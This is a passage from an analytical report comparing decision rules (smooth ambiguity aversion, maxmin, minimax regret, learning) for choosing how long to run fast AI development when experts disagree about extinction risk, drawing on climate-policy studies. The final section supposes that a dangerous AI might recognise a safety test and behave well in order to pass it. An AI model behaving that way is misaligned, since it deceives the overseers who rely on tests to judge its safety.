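g/v(c) = Σ wδe^((η−1)δT) / Σ we^((η−1)δT)

The left side falls as people get richer. The right side is a weighted average of the experts' hazards, and two effects set the weights. Survival is evidence against the pessimist, as in Raiffa's theorem, so it multiplies that expert's weight by e^(−δT). Ambiguity aversion raises the weight by a factor of e^(ηδT). At η = 1 the two effects cancel, and the planner uses the plain average hazard of 0.85 percent a year.

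The table shows this report's calculations. The last column repeats them with the pessimist's initial weight cut from 25 to 12.5 percent and the remaining weight split equally among the other forecasters.

| Ambiguity aversion (η) | Pessimist's adjusted weight | Run length | Expected utility by the linear pool | Run length if the pessimist starts at 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear pool) | 25% | 7.2 years | 6.15 | 13.4 years |
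| 1 | 28% | 6.0 years | 6.15 | 11.1 years |
| 10 | 41% | 2.5 years | 6.09 | 4.4 years |
| 50 | 49% | 0.7 years | 6.03 | 1.3 years |

Raising η from 0 to 10 shortens the best run by almost two thirds, but lowers expected utility under the linear pool's probabilities by only 1 percent. Under those probabilities, expected utility varies little over a wide range of runs, and is at least 6.09 for every run from 2.5 to 13 years. A modest change in the experts' weights can therefore greatly change the length of the best run. The shorter run is much better under the pessimist's probabilities (5.8 against 5.2) but worse under the sceptic's (6.2 against 6.5).

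The planner's initial weights also matter less as η rises. Halving the pessimist's weight adds 6.2 years to the linear pool's run but only about half a year at η = 50. Slides by van der Ploeg (2017) show the same tendency in a climate model whose planner doesn't know whether climate scientists or climate change deniers are right. Without ambiguity aversion, peak warming under the best policy ranges from 3.4 °C, if the planner is sure the deniers are wrong, to 7 °C, if the planner is sure they are right. Ambiguity aversion makes the policy more ambitious, and as it grows without limit, the policy stops depending on the probability that the deniers are right.

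### Why the planner still starts

Even at η = 50, the planner accepts some fast development. Before it begins, at T = 0, humanity has faced no danger from it, so all four experts give the same expected utility, 6, and the adjusted weights equal the original ones for any η. The planner therefore starts if the plain average hazard is below the 1.67 percent cutoff, and the panel's average is 0.85 percent.

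A planner who is more averse to ambiguity (a higher η) stops the AI sooner, but never immediately, because the pessimist gains influence only as running the AI creates a gap between the experts' forecasts. By this report's calculation, the AI runs for roughly 43/η years when η is large, or about two weeks when η = 1,000.

The same reasoning applies when the average hazard is above the cutoff. If the pessimist put the ten-year extinction probability at 50 percent instead of 26, the average hazard would be 1.8 percent, and neither a planner using the linear pool nor any ambiguity-averse planner would start. With the original estimates, a planner who worries that starting is a mistake would have to give the pessimist more than about 53 percent of the weight or use a different rule.

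This result depends on the planner being able to take the risk in small amounts. If most of the danger comes at a single launch, the experts disagree about the risk of even the smallest step the planner can take, and ambiguity aversion can lead the planner to refuse a launch it would otherwise accept, as in the example with the two groups. For the panel, this can happen only if the break-even probability lies between the linear pool's 7.5 percent and the pessimist's 26 percent. Below that range the planner refuses even without ambiguity aversion, and above it even the pessimist would launch.

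### When ambiguity aversion calls for more caution

A planner who dislikes ambiguity looks for policies whose value depends less on who is right, and those can be bold rather than cautious. In *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, Millner and colleagues work out when ambiguity aversion leads to more abatement (deeper cuts in emissions). They assume that each model's expected utility is concave in abatement, so each further cut helps less than the one before. If, at every level of abatement, further cuts help most in the models with the lowest expected utility, more ambiguity aversion leads to more abatement, because abatement brings the forecasts closer together. If further cuts help least in those models, it leads to less.

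In one of their examples, the average damage from climate change is uncertain, and abatement removes a share of the damage at a fixed cost. Ambiguity aversion then raises abatement if its expected benefit exceeds its cost and lowers it otherwise, so it doesn't always lead to more precaution.

For AI, caution means a shorter run, so the condition is that experts with lower expected utility must see less benefit, or more harm, in an extra year. The pessimist always has the lowest expected utility. The effect of an extra year, by an expert's own probabilities, is

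e^(−δT) × [g/c − δu(c)]

A higher hazard makes the bracket smaller or more negative, as the condition requires, but it also shrinks e^(−δT), the chance that humanity is still alive to be harmed. When δT is well below 1, the first effect is larger, and experts with higher hazards see more harm in another year. Once δT is slightly above 1, a higher hazard means less harm from another year, because extinction has probably already happened. At the pessimist's hazard, that point comes after about 34 years. The four experts' ranking by harm first departs from their ranking by hazard after about 85 years, when the concerned expert starts to see more harm in another year than the pessimist does.

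The concavity requirement fails sooner. By the pessimist's probabilities, expected utility is concave only for the first 9.9 years. After that it is convex, because each extra year adds less than the one before to an already large loss. Millner and colleagues' condition therefore holds only for a planner choosing among runs of up to 9.9 years. That covers every run in the table for the equally weighted panel, but not the 11.1 and 13.4 years recommended at low η when the pessimist starts at 12.5 percent.

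The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the result can still hold when the condition fails. In the panel's stopping formula, the average hazard on the right-hand side rises with η at a rate of T times the variance of the hazards. As long as the experts disagree, more ambiguity aversion therefore raises the hazard that the planner acts on at every run length, which shortens the run.

A theorem in *Playing It Safe* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2026) may explain why this is so general. The paper calls one action safer than another if becoming more risk averse can only widen the range of beliefs at which a person prefers it. An action is safer when, for any two circumstances in which the actions rank differently, its payoffs lie within the range of the other's. Here the uncertain circumstance is which expert is right, and the payoff is expected utility. A 6-year run gives an expected utility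 of 5.4 if the pessimist is right and 6.4 if the sceptic is, while a 15.9-year run gives 4.2 or 6.8. The shorter run's payoffs lie within the longer run's range, so a more concave φ favours the shorter run. The same holds for any two runs of up to 49.6 years. Pease and Whitmeyer write about risk aversion, and applying their theorem to AI experts is this report's inference, but the mathematics is the same.

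This argument applies when experts disagree about the danger of developing AI. If they disagree about the downsides of caution, ambiguity aversion can favour less caution. A study summarised in KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) finds that aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity or economic damage increases abatement, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost of abatement reduces it. Some people who oppose a pause in AI development fear that it would let less careful developers take the lead. If experts disagreed mainly about that danger, slow development would be the ambiguous option, and a planner with a high η might speed up.

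### Evidence from climate models

Economists have tested the smooth rule most thoroughly on climate policy, and their results range from a negligible effect to a very large one. Millner and colleagues used DICE, William Nordhaus's model of how economic growth and the climate affect each other. They gave equal weight to 20 published probability distributions for climate sensitivity and compared business as usual with two fixed plans for cutting emissions. They set risk aversion at 2 and the discount rate at 0.1 percent a year.

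With Nordhaus's standard assumptions, 5 °C of warming costs 6.5 percent of world output. A plan to keep carbon dioxide below twice its pre-industrial level is then worth 0.63 percent of consumption without ambiguity aversion and 0.76 percent with an ambiguity aversion coefficient of 50. The value of a stricter plan, with a limit of 1.5 times the pre-industrial level, rises from 0.09 to 0.25 percent. Ambiguity aversion makes both plans more valuable, but each is still worth less than 1 percent of consumption.

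Millner and colleagues then used a steeper damage function, proposed by the economist Martin Weitzman, in which 5 °C of warming costs 25 percent of output. The twice-pre-industrial plan became worth tens of percent of consumption, and an ambiguity aversion coefficient of 10 raised its value substantially. The two damage functions agree closely at 2.5 °C but differ at temperatures nobody has experienced, so the importance of ambiguity aversion depends on the part of the model with the least evidence. The published version, *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (Millner, Dietz and Heal, 2013), describes the effect in such cases as comparable to that of other, much-studied welfare parameters.

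The steeper function matters because it makes expected welfare differ more from one forecast to another. When all 20 distributions lead to similar levels of welfare, shifting weight between them changes little. The AI panel resembles the steep case, because after ten years of fast development expected utility is 6.6 under the sceptic's probabilities and 4.9 under the pessimist's.

Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, study a problem closer to the panel's, in which real experts disagree about a catastrophe. An earlier study had asked 12 climate scientists how likely the Atlantic Ocean's heat-carrying circulation was to collapse at different levels of warming. At 4 °C of warming by 2100, three of them put the chance at 40 percent or more, while three others put it at zero for every level of warming. Berger and colleagues gave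 the experts equal weight and put their estimates into DICE, assuming that a collapse would permanently reduce output by 20 percent.

They measure attitudes to risk and to disagreement on the same scale, so a planner is ambiguity averse when the coefficient for disagreement is higher than the one for risk. The possibility of collapse leads a planner who is indifferent to both to cut emissions between 2010 and 2100 by 13.4 percent more than in standard DICE. This rises to 23 percent when both coefficients are 4, and to 26.6 percent when the coefficient for disagreement alone is then raised to 10. Ambiguity aversion therefore adds less than the possibility of collapse itself does, though it would add more if the collapse cost 30 percent of output.

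Berger and colleagues also replace Millner and colleagues' condition with an easier check of whether the variance of the experts' probabilities falls as abatement rises. The variance does fall in the Atlantic data, because the experts disagree less about a cooler world. In the AI panel, the gap between the highest and lowest extinction probabilities grows from zero at the start to 26 percentage points after ten years, so a shorter run also means less disagreement.

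Other studies find smaller effects. *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) studies a planner who doesn't know the threshold at which the climate will change abruptly. Ambiguity aversion affects policy through its influence on the chance of crossing that threshold and through what the policy is worth before and after the crossing. *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, by Jensen and Traeger, describes the resulting premium on the social cost of carbon (the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide) as only moderate.

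Jensen and Traeger's own draft casts the most doubt on the importance of ambiguity aversion. The planner in their model learns about climate sensitivity each year and adjusts emissions accordingly. Raising the coefficient of ambiguity aversion from 0 to 80 adds less than $4 to the social cost of carbon in 2015. They argue that studies with fixed policies, such as Millner and colleagues', find larger effects because the planner in those models can't react to bad news. When they move their model far from its best path, to high carbon levels with great uncertainty, the premium for ambiguity aversion reaches almost 150 percent.

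It isn't obvious which result carries over to AI. A planner who can slow down after a warning is in the same position as Jensen and Traeger's planner, and would gain less from ambiguity aversion. But the warning would have to come before extinction, because nobody would be left to adjust the policy afterward. The panel's planner chooses T once and can't react, which is one reason the run lengths respond so strongly to η.

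### How much ambiguity aversion is reasonable

To use the rule, a planner needs a value for η. Experiments give good evidence that η is above zero for policymakers. Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, interviewed 80 participants from 49 countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference. About half were negotiators, and the rest came mainly from campaign groups and universities. Participants chose between urns and bet on the colour of a ball, with a prize of €50 for a few people selected at random.

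One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls. Participants knew nothing about a second urn except what two experts with excellent track records had told them. One expert said that all the balls were red, and the other said that all were black. Participants could choose which colour to bet on, so someone who trusted the experts equally had an even chance of winning from either urn. A coin toss determined whether a third urn was all red or all black, to test whether people simply struggle with uncertainty in two stages.

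Berger and Bosetti conclude that the policymakers were generally ambiguity averse, and not necessarily because they couldn't combine probabilities. The participants' country and skill with numbers affected how they treated the coin-toss urn, but not how they treated ambiguity. The expert urn, in which the experts disagree completely, closely resembles the planner's problem. But the choices show only that people dislike such disagreement, and Berger and Bosetti acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well urn experiments predict decisions outside the laboratory.

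Their earlier paper, *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (Berger and Bosetti, 2016), estimates the shape of φ. Its data from students and policymakers fit constant relative ambiguity aversion, which corresponds to the power function that the panel uses. This form is practical because the choice of T still doesn't depend on N or ρ. Doubling the population doubles every expected utility, and under a power function, scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change which T is best. Klibanoff and colleagues also describe an exponential form of φ, under which a larger population would make the planner more cautious.

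Millner and colleagues cite a calibration by Gollier and Gierlinger that puts the coefficient between 5 and 10, assuming that people would give up 10 percent of a bet's expected value to avoid unknown odds. A study of asset prices by Ju and Miao gives 8.9. With η = 10, the panel's formula gives a run of 2.5 years.

However, they don't measure the same thing, because the power function depends on where utility is set to zero. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't affect decisions under expected utility or the linear pool, but it changes the effect of φ. Jones sets death at zero, which makes a year of life today worth 6. Millner and colleagues use a utility function with the same risk aversion that reaches zero only at infinite consumption. On that scale, a year of life today is worth −1 and extinction −7. By this report's calculation, a coefficient of 10 then gives a run of 0.6 years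 instead of 2.5. Millner and colleagues warn in a footnote that calibrations depend on this choice.

Estimating η from laboratory bets makes this problem worse. Suppose someone values a bet with completely unknown odds as much as one with a known 45 percent chance of winning (the 10 percent premium). If losing the bet counts as zero utility, η is about 0.5 and the panel's run is 6.6 years. If extinction counts as zero, winning a $50 prize barely changes a utility of 6, so explaining the same choice requires an η of about 5,800, and the run lasts about three days. Neither figure is a sensible guide to AI policy, and the experiments don't determine which zero to use.

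The choice of η also depends on whose aversion should count. In a study of collective decisions, Pivato finds that his conditions for respecting individual preferences imply no link between people's attitudes to ambiguity and society's. A planner who represents ambiguity-averse citizens could therefore choose a low η without contradicting those conditions.

A more useful approach is to ask what a given η implies about the decision. Berger and colleagues calculate a "distorted probability", the known risk that the planner would treat as being as bad as the ambiguous one. The table shows this report's own calculations, which apply the idea to a single launch. They give equal weight to the two medians from the adversarial collaboration, 0.1 percent and 25 percent, and assign extinction zero utility.

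| Ambiguity aversion (η) | Known extinction probability the planner finds equally bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.55% |
| 1 | 13.4% |
| 5 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 19.7% |
| 50 | 23.9% |

A planner can consider these comparisons without first choosing a coefficient. When experts have argued for eight weeks and barely changed their estimates, it seems defensible to treat their disagreement like a known risk of 15 or 20 percent. At η = 50, the equivalent known risk is about 24 percent, only one percentage point below the worried group's 25 percent, even though the planner initially gives the sceptics half the weight.

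## Maxmin: planning for the most worried expert

Under the smooth rule, the panel's run gets shorter as ambiguity aversion rises, but it never reaches zero. A maxmin planner, who judges each policy by its worst expected utility, doesn't start. The run lengths below are this report's own calculations from the worked example.

### The rule and its axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule its standard form. If C is the set of priors, the planner values a policy f at

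J(f) = the minimum, over every P in C, of EU_P(f)

where EU_P(f) is the policy's expected utility under the probability P. The planner then chooses the policy with the highest J.

They derived the rule from conditions on people's choices, as Savage did for expected utility. They started from independence, a relative of the sure-thing principle. If you like two options equally, independence requires you to stay indifferent when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third option. Ellsberg's unknown urn shows why people break it. Suppose a bettor thinks between 40 and 60 percent of the balls are red, and judges each bet by the worst case. A $100 bet on red is then worth $40, and so is a bet on black. Letting a coin choose the colour, as Raiffa's students did, is worth $50. Under independence, the coin toss could be worth no more than either bet.

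The coin toss is a hedge because each bet does well when the other does badly. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore keep independence only where the third option has the same result in every circumstance and so can't act as a hedge. They add a condition called uncertainty aversion, under which a coin toss between two equally good options is at least as good as either. Anyone who meets these conditions and a few standard ones behaves as if they had a set of priors and judged every option by its lowest expected utility across that set. Only one closed, convex set fits their choices.

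The set in the theorem therefore describes how the planner chooses, and it need not include every estimate an expert has published. But Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer an interpretation, going back to the statistician Abraham Wald, in which the set contains every distribution that might be true. Under that interpretation, a planner who thinks one of the four experts is right, but has no idea which, would have to include all four estimates.

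### One pessimist among a thousand

The panel's experts disagree only about the hazard, so the expert with the highest hazard estimate gives the lowest value to every run longer than zero. The maxmin planner therefore adopts that expert's best run length, which is zero.

The maxmin planner's decision doesn't depend on how many experts hold each view. If 999 experts accepted the sceptic's hazard and one accepted the pessimist's, the planner still wouldn't start the AI, whereas a planner using the linear pool would run it for 49 years.

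Removing the pessimist from the original panel lengthens the maxmin run from 0 to 15.9 years, which is the concerned expert's choice. It lengthens the linear pool's run slightly more, from 7.2 to about 24 years. In a panel of four, then, both rules depend on one person. As the panel grows, the linear pool becomes less sensitive to that person, but the maxmin rule doesn't.

A maxmin planner also treats all of the pessimist's estimates above about 15 percent the same, because any of them rules out a start. If the pessimist lowered the ten-year extinction probability from 26 to 10 percent, the run would last 4.0 years, but raising it to 90 percent would change nothing.

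The timing of the risk matters as much. A planner applying the maxmin rule to the two groups in the adversarial collaboration would need to know whether the worried group's 25 percent risk was spread evenly to 2100 or concentrated in ten years, because the rule allows fast development only if the risk is spread evenly.

### When planning for the worst is reasonable

The philosopher John Rawls defended a similar rule, usually spelled "maximin", for special circumstances. As Sunstein describes them, the chooser can't put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, cares very little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst results of the other options.

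Extinction is hard to accept, and estimates from 0.1 to 26 percent are a poor basis for a single probability. The condition about gains is more doubtful. Because the worked example caps utility, a planner gives up fairly little by stopping, with an expected utility of 6 instead of 6.15 under the linear pool's probabilities. The condition fails if utility has no cap, or if AI greatly lengthens lives. In Jones's version where AI halves mortality, even the pessimist would adopt it, and so would a maxmin planner.

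Rawls's rule is stricter than Gilboa and Schmeidler's because it compares the worst outcomes and ignores their probabilities. If the sceptic were the only expert on the panel, a planner using Rawls's rule would refuse any fast development, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction still leaves extinction possible. A planner using Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would take the sceptic's probability into account and run the AI for 49.6 years.

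Sunstein, who uses AI as one of his examples, is wary of the strict maxmin rule. He sees serious problems when removing the worst case is very costly, gives up large benefits or "miracles", or creates uncertain risks of its own. He also calls the usual alternative, treating all the possibilities as equally likely, essentially arbitrary. That criticism also applies to the panel's equal weights.

### Who belongs in the set

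Since one expert can decide the outcome, the planner's main decision is which experts to include. Sunstein describes the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's proposal to apply Rawls's rule only to threats that pass a minimum test of plausibility. That test would exclude someone who put the risk at 90 percent because of a dream. It is unlikely to exclude the pessimist, whose 26 percent is close to the median among the worried specialists in the adversarial collaboration. Anyone who wants to exclude that estimate has to find fault with the reasoning behind it.

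The planner also shouldn't invent a worse forecast than anyone on the panel holds. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) studies a society that follows the maxmin rule and respects two specified kinds of agreement among its members. Society's set of priors contains only weighted averages of the members' priors, so it adds no ambiguity beyond their disagreement. Such a planner couldn't add a 50 percent forecast as a precaution, but could leave out the pessimist's forecast.

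Trimming is a cruder way to limit one person's influence. If the planner drops the highest and lowest estimates, the moderate and the concerned expert remain, and the run is 15.9 years. But this discards half the panel, and in a larger panel one expert can still decide the outcome. With 100 experts, a planner who drops the five highest estimates ignores five pessimists completely but refuses to start if there are six.

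Limits on the weights have a less abrupt effect. If every expert must have at least 20 percent of the weight, the maxmin rule gives all the remaining weight to the pessimist, and the run lasts 2.7 years.

Athanassoglou, Bosetti and de Maere d'Aertrycke (2012), in *Ambiguous Aggregation of Expert Opinions*, limit the weights in another way. Their planner begins with equal weights and considers every other set of weights within a chosen distance:

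(w₁ − 1/n)² + (w₂ − 1/n)² + … + (wₙ − 1/n)² ≤ b

Here n is the number of experts. Setting b to 0 gives the linear pool. With four experts, setting b to 0.75 allows one person to receive all the weight. On the AI panel, setting b to 0.1 allows the pessimist to receive up to 52 percent of the weight and gives a run of about two months. If b is above 0.107, there is no run.

The effect of b depends on the size of the panel. With 20 experts, five holding each of the panel's four views, the balance of opinion is the same as before, but a b of 0.1 would let the five pessimists have a combined 86 percent of the weight, and the planner wouldn't start. The planner therefore needs to take the number of experts into account when choosing b. Otherwise, adding experts with the same mix of views will make the policy more cautious.

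### Mixing the worst case with the best

Athanassoglou and colleagues also soften the rule itself, with a formula known as α-maxmin:

value of a policy = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility)

An α of 1 is the maxmin rule, and an α of 0 counts only the most hopeful forecast. For the panel, the lowest figure always comes from the pessimist and the highest from the sceptic. The planner therefore acts as if pooling these two experts linearly, with weight α on the pessimist.

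Starting is worthwhile if the weighted average of the two hazards is below the cutoff of 1.67 percent a year:

0.03α + 0.0001(1 − α) < 0.0167

The planner chooses some fast development only when α, the weight on the worst case, is below about 0.55, so even a planner who leans only slightly towards the worst case rejects it entirely. Fast development lasts 1.0 year at an α of 0.5, 9.0 years at 0.25 and 21 years at 0.1. An α of 0.29 gives 7.2 years, the same as the linear pool.

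The formula uses the most optimistic estimate as well as the most pessimistic, but it leaves out those in between. The moderate and the concerned expert could change their estimates to any others within the panel's range without affecting the result. The cutoff for α also depends on the pessimist's estimate. If that expert's ten-year probability rose from 26 to 50 percent, α would have to be below 0.24 for the planner to start.

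### When delay is the worst case

All four experts agree that stopping is worth 6, an assumption of Jones's simple model that many people would dispute. They may think, like Bostrom, that people would die because a delay held back better medicine, or fear that less careful developers would take the lead.

The next table gives invented values for two experts who compare going ahead with stopping.

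| | Going ahead | Stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Expert worried about AI | 4.5 | 6 |
| Expert worried about delay | 6.4 | 4 |
| Lowest value | 4.5 | 4 |

The 4 could mean that stopping leaves a one in three chance that a careless rival builds the AI and kills everyone, since two thirds of 6 is 4.

A planner who listened only to the expert worried about AI would stop. A maxmin planner who listens to both experts goes ahead, because the worst-case value of going ahead is 4.5 and that of stopping is 4. Adding the second expert has made the planner bolder about AI, and the lowest value for each policy now comes from a different expert. If the chance of a catastrophe after stopping were below one in four, both experts would value stopping at more than 4.5 and the planner would stop.

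Pease and Whitmeyer point out that, in general, a maxmin decision maker becomes more ambiguity averse when the set of priors grows, but the new priors may be ones under which the safe action is especially bad. So their theorem about safer actions, which explains why the smooth rule shortens the panel's run, doesn't extend to larger sets of priors. Neither policy in the table is safer by their definition, because neither policy's values lie within the other's range, but a larger set changes the choice in the same way.

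A larger set of experts can't make a maxmin planner bolder if they all agree on the value of stopping. Stopping is then a constant option, one with the same result in every circumstance. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) calls one preference more ambiguity averse than another if it favours a constant option whenever the other does. In the original panel, stopping is worth 6 whoever is right. Adding experts who agree about that can lower the value of a run but not the value of stopping, so a planner who has chosen to stop will never change course because of them. This guarantee doesn't hold in the two-expert example, where stopping is worth 6 or 4 depending on who is right.

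The planner could also hedge with a lottery between the two policies. Both experts would value a 51 percent chance of going ahead at about 5.2, which is better than the worst case of either policy. Nobody would want to decide the future of AI by lottery, but an intermediate policy, such as slower development under shared safety rules, might have values close to the lottery's. A maxmin planner would then prefer it to both extremes. Hedging doesn't help with the original panel, because the pessimist's value is the lowest for every run and for every lottery between runs.

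In climate policy, the expert whose view gives the worst case depends on the policy. An article on VoxEU, an economics site, compares pricing carbon with not pricing it in the situation from van der Ploeg's slides, where the planner can't be sure whether climate change deniers are right. The worst case for a carbon price is that the deniers are right and the price wastes money. The worst case for having no price is severe warming. The waste is a much smaller loss, so the maxmin rule favours a price, even if the deniers have a 99 percent chance of being right. Maximising expected welfare also favours a price if that chance is less than 70 percent.

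Planning for ambiguity can also favour a new technology. Athanassoglou and colleagues applied their method to a survey of solar energy experts, who disagreed about how far research spending would cut costs. They found a good case for spending more, and possibly a stronger one once they allowed for ambiguity. The worry there was missing out on cheap energy. For AI, the result depends on whether the most alarming forecast in the set concerns development or delay.

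### Whether forecasters gain by exaggerating

Although the most alarming forecast decides the policy, no expert in the original panel has a reason to exaggerate, as long as each wants the run that is best by their own probabilities. The pessimist already gets that run. The others want longer runs, but they can't get them by lowering their estimates, because the pessimist's forecast still decides the policy, or by raising them. Without the pessimist, the same reasoning applies to the concerned expert, who gets their preferred run of 15.9 years by being honest.

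The linear pool rewards exaggeration. It allows 7.2 years of development when the pessimist wants none, and the pessimist could stop development by claiming a ten-year risk of 47 percent instead of 26. Under the softer versions of maxmin, a smaller exaggeration is enough. The pessimist has to claim 28 percent at an α of 0.5, or 33 percent if each expert has a minimum weight of 20 percent. Softening maxmin to limit the pessimist's power therefore gives the pessimist a reason to exaggerate.

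The objection is stronger when forecasters have other aims. Someone who opposes AI because it threatens jobs might privately put the ten-year risk at 1 percent but report 16 percent. One such person in a panel of 100 would keep the maxmin planner from starting. A planner using the linear pool would still start if the other 99 agreed with the moderate, even if this person said extinction was certain. Penalties for bad forecasts can't discourage this lie, since nobody would be left to impose them after an extinction, and survival wouldn't prove a 16 percent forecast wrong.

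Experts can also gain by exaggerating when they disagree about the danger of delay. In the two-expert example, the expert worried about AI wants to stop, but the planner goes ahead. This expert can make the planner stop by cutting the reported value of going ahead from 4.5 to 3.9. The other expert can then reverse the decision by cutting the reported value of stopping to 3.8. Each has a reason to overstate the harm of the other's preferred policy, so the planner ends up choosing between two exaggerated estimates. Public arguments about a pause in AI development are open to the same problem, since both sides can point to a catastrophe.

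### Worst-case and equal-weight choices in climate models

Nobody has compared these rules on a full set of models of AI risk, but climate economists have run a similar comparison. For *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models by combining published assumptions about economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They found the best policy for each model, then tested all 100 policies in all 100 models.

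They chose among the policies by minimax regret rather than maxmin. A policy's regret in a model is the gap between its result and the best result possible in that model. The planner chooses the policy whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

The minimax regret policy ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly 30 years earlier than a policy that gives every model equal weight and maximises expected welfare. Under the minimax regret policy, warming peaks at between 1.8 and 2.6 °C, depending on the model. Across all the combinations of policies and models, the peak ranges from 1.8 to 5 °C. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes about four times as much average regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about 15 times as high.

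Some of the 30-year gap may have little to do with worst cases. Rennels and colleagues also chose the policy with the lowest average regret, and it also reaches zero emissions in 2050. If regret is a simple difference in welfare, the policy with the lowest average regret should also have the highest average welfare, because the best possible result in each model is fixed. The equal-weight policy should then have done at least as well on average regret. But they optimised that policy separately and chose the others from the list of 100, so the limits of the list, or the units in which they measured regret, probably explain part of the gap.

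For the AI panel, minimax regret gives a run of 5.4 years. That run is worth 0.54 less than the best run by the sceptic's probabilities, and 0.54 less than stopping at once by the pessimist's. A shorter run would increase the sceptic's regret, and a longer run would increase the pessimist's.

The next table compares this rule with the others when the panel changes.

| Panel | Linear pool | Maxmin | α-maxmin, α = 0.5 | Minimax regret |
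|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four experts | 7.2 years | 0 | 1.0 year | 5.4 years |
| A fifth expert agrees with the sceptic | 9.9 years | 0 | 1.0 year | 5.4 years |
| The sceptic leaves | 3.9 years | 0 | 0.7 years | 4.3 years |
| The pessimist leaves | 23.9 years | 15.9 years | 22.7 years | 24.8 years |

Only the linear pool changes when another expert joins the sceptic. Minimax regret depends partly on the sceptic's view, because a planner who stops at once gives up a lot if the sceptic is right, but it doesn't depend on how many experts share that view.

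Choosing by regret also has a weakness that maxmin doesn't, because its recommendation depends on which policies the analyst put on the list, including ones that nobody would choose. Suppose a law limits fast development to ten years. The limit is well above the planner's 5.4 years, so it shouldn't matter, but it lowers the best result the sceptic could have hoped for and therefore the sceptic's regret. The planner's run falls from 5.4 years to 3.5, while the maxmin run stays at zero.

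Rennels and colleagues' planner, like the panel's, chooses a policy at the start and can't revise it as evidence comes in. The researchers leave the effect of learning to later work.

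## Changing the pace as evidence arrives

So far, every planner in the worked example has chosen a run length once and kept to it, but a real planner would watch what happened and reconsider. From here on, T is calendar time, so a ten-year run takes ten years and the planner can stop at any point. The value of a run still depends on consumption when it ends and on the chance of surviving it. All figures for the panel are this report's own calculations.

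### What a safe record changes

Under the linear pool, each safe year lowers the pessimist's weight, from 25 percent at the start to 20 after ten years and 7 after 50. This doesn't change the plan, because the 7.2-year run already allows for it, and the planner still wants to stop at the end of it.

A maxmin planner usually learns by applying Bayes' rule to each expert's probabilities separately and keeping all of them. With this panel, the planner would still want to stop however long the safe record, because the pessimist is certain that the hazard is 3 percent a year. By the pessimist's probabilities, a safe decade has a 74 percent chance, and the eleventh year is as dangerous as the first.

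The planner could instead drop experts who predicted the record badly. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2021) sets out a general method of this kind, which keeps only the priors that made the evidence likely enough and applies Bayes' rule to those. Suppose an expert stays only if they gave the safe record at least half the probability that the best predictor did. The best predictor is the sceptic, who thought survival almost certain, so the pessimist drops out after about 23 years. Dropping the pessimist then makes no difference, because the concerned expert, now the most worried, would have stopped after 15.9 years.

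A stricter threshold removes experts sooner. If experts must predict at least 90 percent as well as the best, the planner drops the pessimist after 3.5 years and can follow the concerned expert to 15.9. If the planner keeps only the best predictor, only the sceptic remains after a single safe day, and the run is 49.6 years. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2019) offers a gentler rule that shrinks the whole set towards the best predictor instead of removing experts, and lets the planner choose how far to shrink it.

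All of this assumes that there is a track record to judge. A maxmin planner with the original panel never starts running the AI, so the pessimist's forecast is never tested unless companies or another country run it anyway. Even with a track record, the same safe years can justify stopping today or continuing for decades, depending on a threshold that the evidence does not determine.

### How a smooth planner abandons a plan

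With ambiguity aversion (η) of 10, the smooth rule recommends running the AI for 2.5 years. Suppose the planner does so, survives, and then reconsiders the problem, using Bayes' rule to update the weights on the experts.

Stopping now has the same value whichever expert is right, because the danger so far has already passed. The experts disagree only about the danger still to come, and their estimates for the next few months differ very little. The planner therefore gives the pessimist hardly any extra weight and carries on, then does the same a month later. A planner who keeps reconsidering stops only when one more moment of AI isn't worth the average hazard under the updated weights, which is the linear pool's stopping condition. So the run lasts 7.2 years whatever the value of η.

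By the standard the planner used on the first day, the 7.2-year run was worth as much as a guaranteed utility of 5.87. That is less than the 2.5-year plan, at 6.06, and less than never starting, at 6. A planner who foresees the change of mind and cannot prevent it would do better not to start.

Economists call a planner dynamically consistent if they still want to follow their plan when the time comes. A planner who uses the linear pool is consistent in this sense, and so is one who uses the maxmin rule with this panel, because the pessimist's forecast is the worst one for every run at every date. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) notes that the maxmin rule is not dynamically consistent in general. The inconsistency arises when new evidence can change which expert is the most worried.

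### A free test that makes the planner worse off

In the invented example from the first section, slow development is worth 100, and fast development is worth 120 if humanity survives and zero if it doesn't. Two experts now agree that fast development has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. Its expected value is then 108, so the planner chooses it.

Someone then offers a free safety test of the AI system. Both experts put the probability of a pass at one half, but they disagree about what a pass would mean. One thinks a dangerous system would always fail, while the other thinks it would recognise the test and behave well, and so always pass.

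| | Extinction probability, expert who trusts the test | Extinction probability, expert who distrusts it | Worst-case value of fast development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 10% | 108 |
| After a pass | 0 | 20% | 96 |
| After a fail | 20% | 0 | 96 |

Whichever result the test gives, one expert will put the risk at 20 percent, and the maxmin planner will switch to slow development. The planner therefore knows beforehand that taking the free test means giving up a utility of 108 for a guaranteed 100. Dropping experts who predicted the result poorly doesn't help, because the two experts agreed on the probability of each result. A smooth planner does the same as the maxmin planner if η is above about 17. For a planner using the linear pool, the experts' readings of the result cancel out, so the risk estimate stays at 10 percent and the planner loses nothing by taking the test.

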